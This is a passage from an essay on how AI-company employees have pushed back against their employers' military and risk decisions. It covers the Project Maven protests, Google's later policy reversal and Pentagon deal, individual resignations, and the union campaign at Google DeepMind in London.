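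There are other reasons not to apply the results directly to AI developers. A judge or an election official often has a legal power that the government needs and can't quickly transfer, whereas a manager can usually give a training task to another engineer. Constitutions and election laws also prohibit certain acts, so colleagues who disagree about politics may still agree that an order is illegal. Engineers have no such rule for when a training run is too dangerous. The violence that opponents of authoritarian governments face is a weaker reason, because the study covers elected governments, and most people who turned against them reportedly risked their careers and friendships, as AI staff do.

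### Project Maven

In 2018, Google employees learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned, and some refused work.

Separately, Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap," a security feature that isolates sensitive data from other customers' computers. The feature would have helped Google compete for sensitive military contracts, though it was not part of Maven. According to Bloomberg's sources, managers agreed to postpone it. The engineers had refused a specific piece of work, and their superiors negotiated because they were good at it.

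In June 2018, Google said it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated international norms. In October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the contract would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The engineers' refusal may have contributed to the lack of certifications.

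Google did not give its staff everything they wanted. It finished the work it had agreed to do and said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The program also continued, and Maven has reportedly helped select targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

No one can say how much each tactic contributed. The petition showed how widespread the objection was, the resignations showed that some people were serious, and the engineers withheld something Google needed. The staff also had an advantage because Google valued the Maven contract at only $9 million. In terms of Clark and colleagues' model, the value of keeping the staff (*S*) far exceeded the value of what was in dispute.

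### How Google changed its policy

On February 4, 2025, less than seven years after adopting them, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and later cited a more dangerous world as part of the reason. In April 2026, although more than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified work, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." Under the contract, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto a lawful operation.

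Google had also become less tolerant of protest. *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (The National, 2026) reports that the company dismissed 28 employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion contract with Israel. The employees had held sit-ins, which are easier to punish than a refusal to write one piece of software.

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alexander Turner (2026) describes trying to prevent the Pentagon deal from inside. Turner, then a research scientist there, judged that Google could ignore a hundred ordinary engineers leaving, but not a few people it couldn't replace. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that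 crossed their red lines.

Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which the Pentagon was punishing for refusing similar terms. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal that would have limited military uses and set up a review body. Hassabis referred it to senior policy staff, and Turner says he received no assessment before Google signed the deal. He then resigned without another job. He knew of only one other person who left over the deal.

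Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave. That is plausible, but he can't know what Dean said privately, and the Pentagon might have refused binding limits anyway. His reason for relying on one person is more persuasive. If ten senior employees threatened to leave, he argues, Google could offer each $15 million to stay. That would cost at most $150 million, and once a few had accepted, the others would doubt that anyone was still committed. The OpenAI staff who threatened to walk out in 2023 had less reason for such doubts because nearly all their colleagues had signed the same letter.

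The 2018 protests had a lasting effect. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to depend on Google because it had dropped the earlier contract. These officials worried more after Google researchers signed the brief for Anthropic. But Google had stronger reasons to agree in 2026 than in 2018. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* lists OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that accepted comparable deals. Google had also seen the government label Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors.

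### Public statements by staff who intend to stay

Hubinger and Marks were not the first AI employees to criticize the race publicly and stay. In a 2025 discussion, an Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless. The employee thought a global moratorium lasting decades would probably be an improvement, but considered the job worthwhile because it gave Anthropic more influence. Saying such things inside the company had not brought social penalties. An OpenAI employee opposed a ban but defended a colleague's freedom to argue for one.

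A Google DeepMind researcher in the same discussion was more cautious. Large companies let staff speak to journalists and appear on podcasts only if they trust them not to cause embarrassment, and press departments often insist on approving the recording. Someone who said something inflammatory would probably lose that permission, and could be dismissed for repeatedly ignoring instructions. The researcher thought an internal memo would do more good, and doubted that a few more warnings would influence politicians who had already heard from Hinton.

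Others answered that silence misleads the public. If safety researchers talk cheerfully about their experiments on podcasts, listeners may conclude that the experts have the situation under control. One participant had heard elected officials remark that AI companies never ask the government to stop everyone, themselves included. Staff can fairly keep some opinions to themselves, as employees in most industries do, but they have less reason to when the subject is the danger of their employer's own product and their job is to assess it.

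A public statement also disrupts a company less than a refusal, because the work continues. Turner argues that this can eventually make such statements worthless. When people pledge never to support autonomous weapons and then stay silent at a company that sells unrestricted AI to a military that wants such weapons, managers learn that they can ignore the next pledge. He thinks signatories should explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, renounce it, or leave. The first option is reasonable, since a contract that doesn't forbid a weapon is not the same as a contract to build one, but others can judge the explanation only if the signatory gives it.

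### Unions as a channel for voice

Petitions and refusals depend on people who may tire, move or lose their jobs, while a union can continue after they leave. In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff applied Hirschman's theory to unions. They found that American union members quit less often than comparable workers without a union, even at the same pay. They argued that a union lets people try to fix a bad job through bargaining and formal complaints instead of leaving it. Union members also tended to report more dissatisfaction with their jobs, which fits this account because people who expect to be heard have a reason to complain. The evidence did not come from an experiment, though, and union jobs often reward long service in ways that also discourage quitting.

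Freeman and Medoff argued that a company without a union learns mainly from the workers most likely to leave, while a union has to represent the typical member. This could be a disadvantage for risk-concerned staff, who are a minority at most developers. A union might use its influence to bargain over salaries, as one reader of *Do you work at an AI lab?* feared.

The most advanced attempt at a leading developer is at Google DeepMind in London. In May 2026, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) members who voted there backed a bid for recognition, though the vote is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff thought. The CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognize them as representatives of at least 1,000 employees. According to Computer Weekly, the workers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, restore the old commitment on weapons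 and surveillance, and create an independent ethics body. They also wanted an individual right to refuse to work on projects they thought immoral.

An employee with such a right could refuse work without depending on her manager's goodwill. The right would not by itself stop a project, since the company could ask someone else. For that reason the organizers have also discussed "research strikes," in which staff would stop improving products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant. One employee told The National that they had turned to a union after management ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures.

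After talks with Google failed, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles recognition disputes, to clear the way for a ballot. They applied on November 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. A union official said that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff both for and against the union. Earlier that month, Google had agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right of entry, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

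Winning the ballot might not give staff a say over military contracts. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) said on December 1 that about 1,200 employees were expected to vote soon, and that management maintained they could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law limits what a company must discuss with a union it has been forced to recognize, although the company can agree to discuss more. The unions could argue that what an engineer has to build is a working condition. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) suggests that even a union with narrow powers could embarrass Google publicly.

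Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had helped with the campaign, resigned before the ballot because she was ashamed of working for Google. She also published DeepMind's employment contract, which barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. DeepMind had also restricted its staff's freedom to join competitors. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is now considering changes to existing contracts.

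Staff at American developers are further behind in organizing. Only 3.7 percent of US workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with about 10 percent of workers elsewhere. Google's American staff can join the Alphabet Workers Union, but it is not recognized to bargain for them. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic were interested in organizing, partly because they worried about the company concentrating too much power. The employee also thought that Americans cared more about AI's danger to humanity than about military contracts, and that this concern could start a separate union movement. The London organizers think they should act now, while Google would still struggle to replace them with new recruits or with AI.
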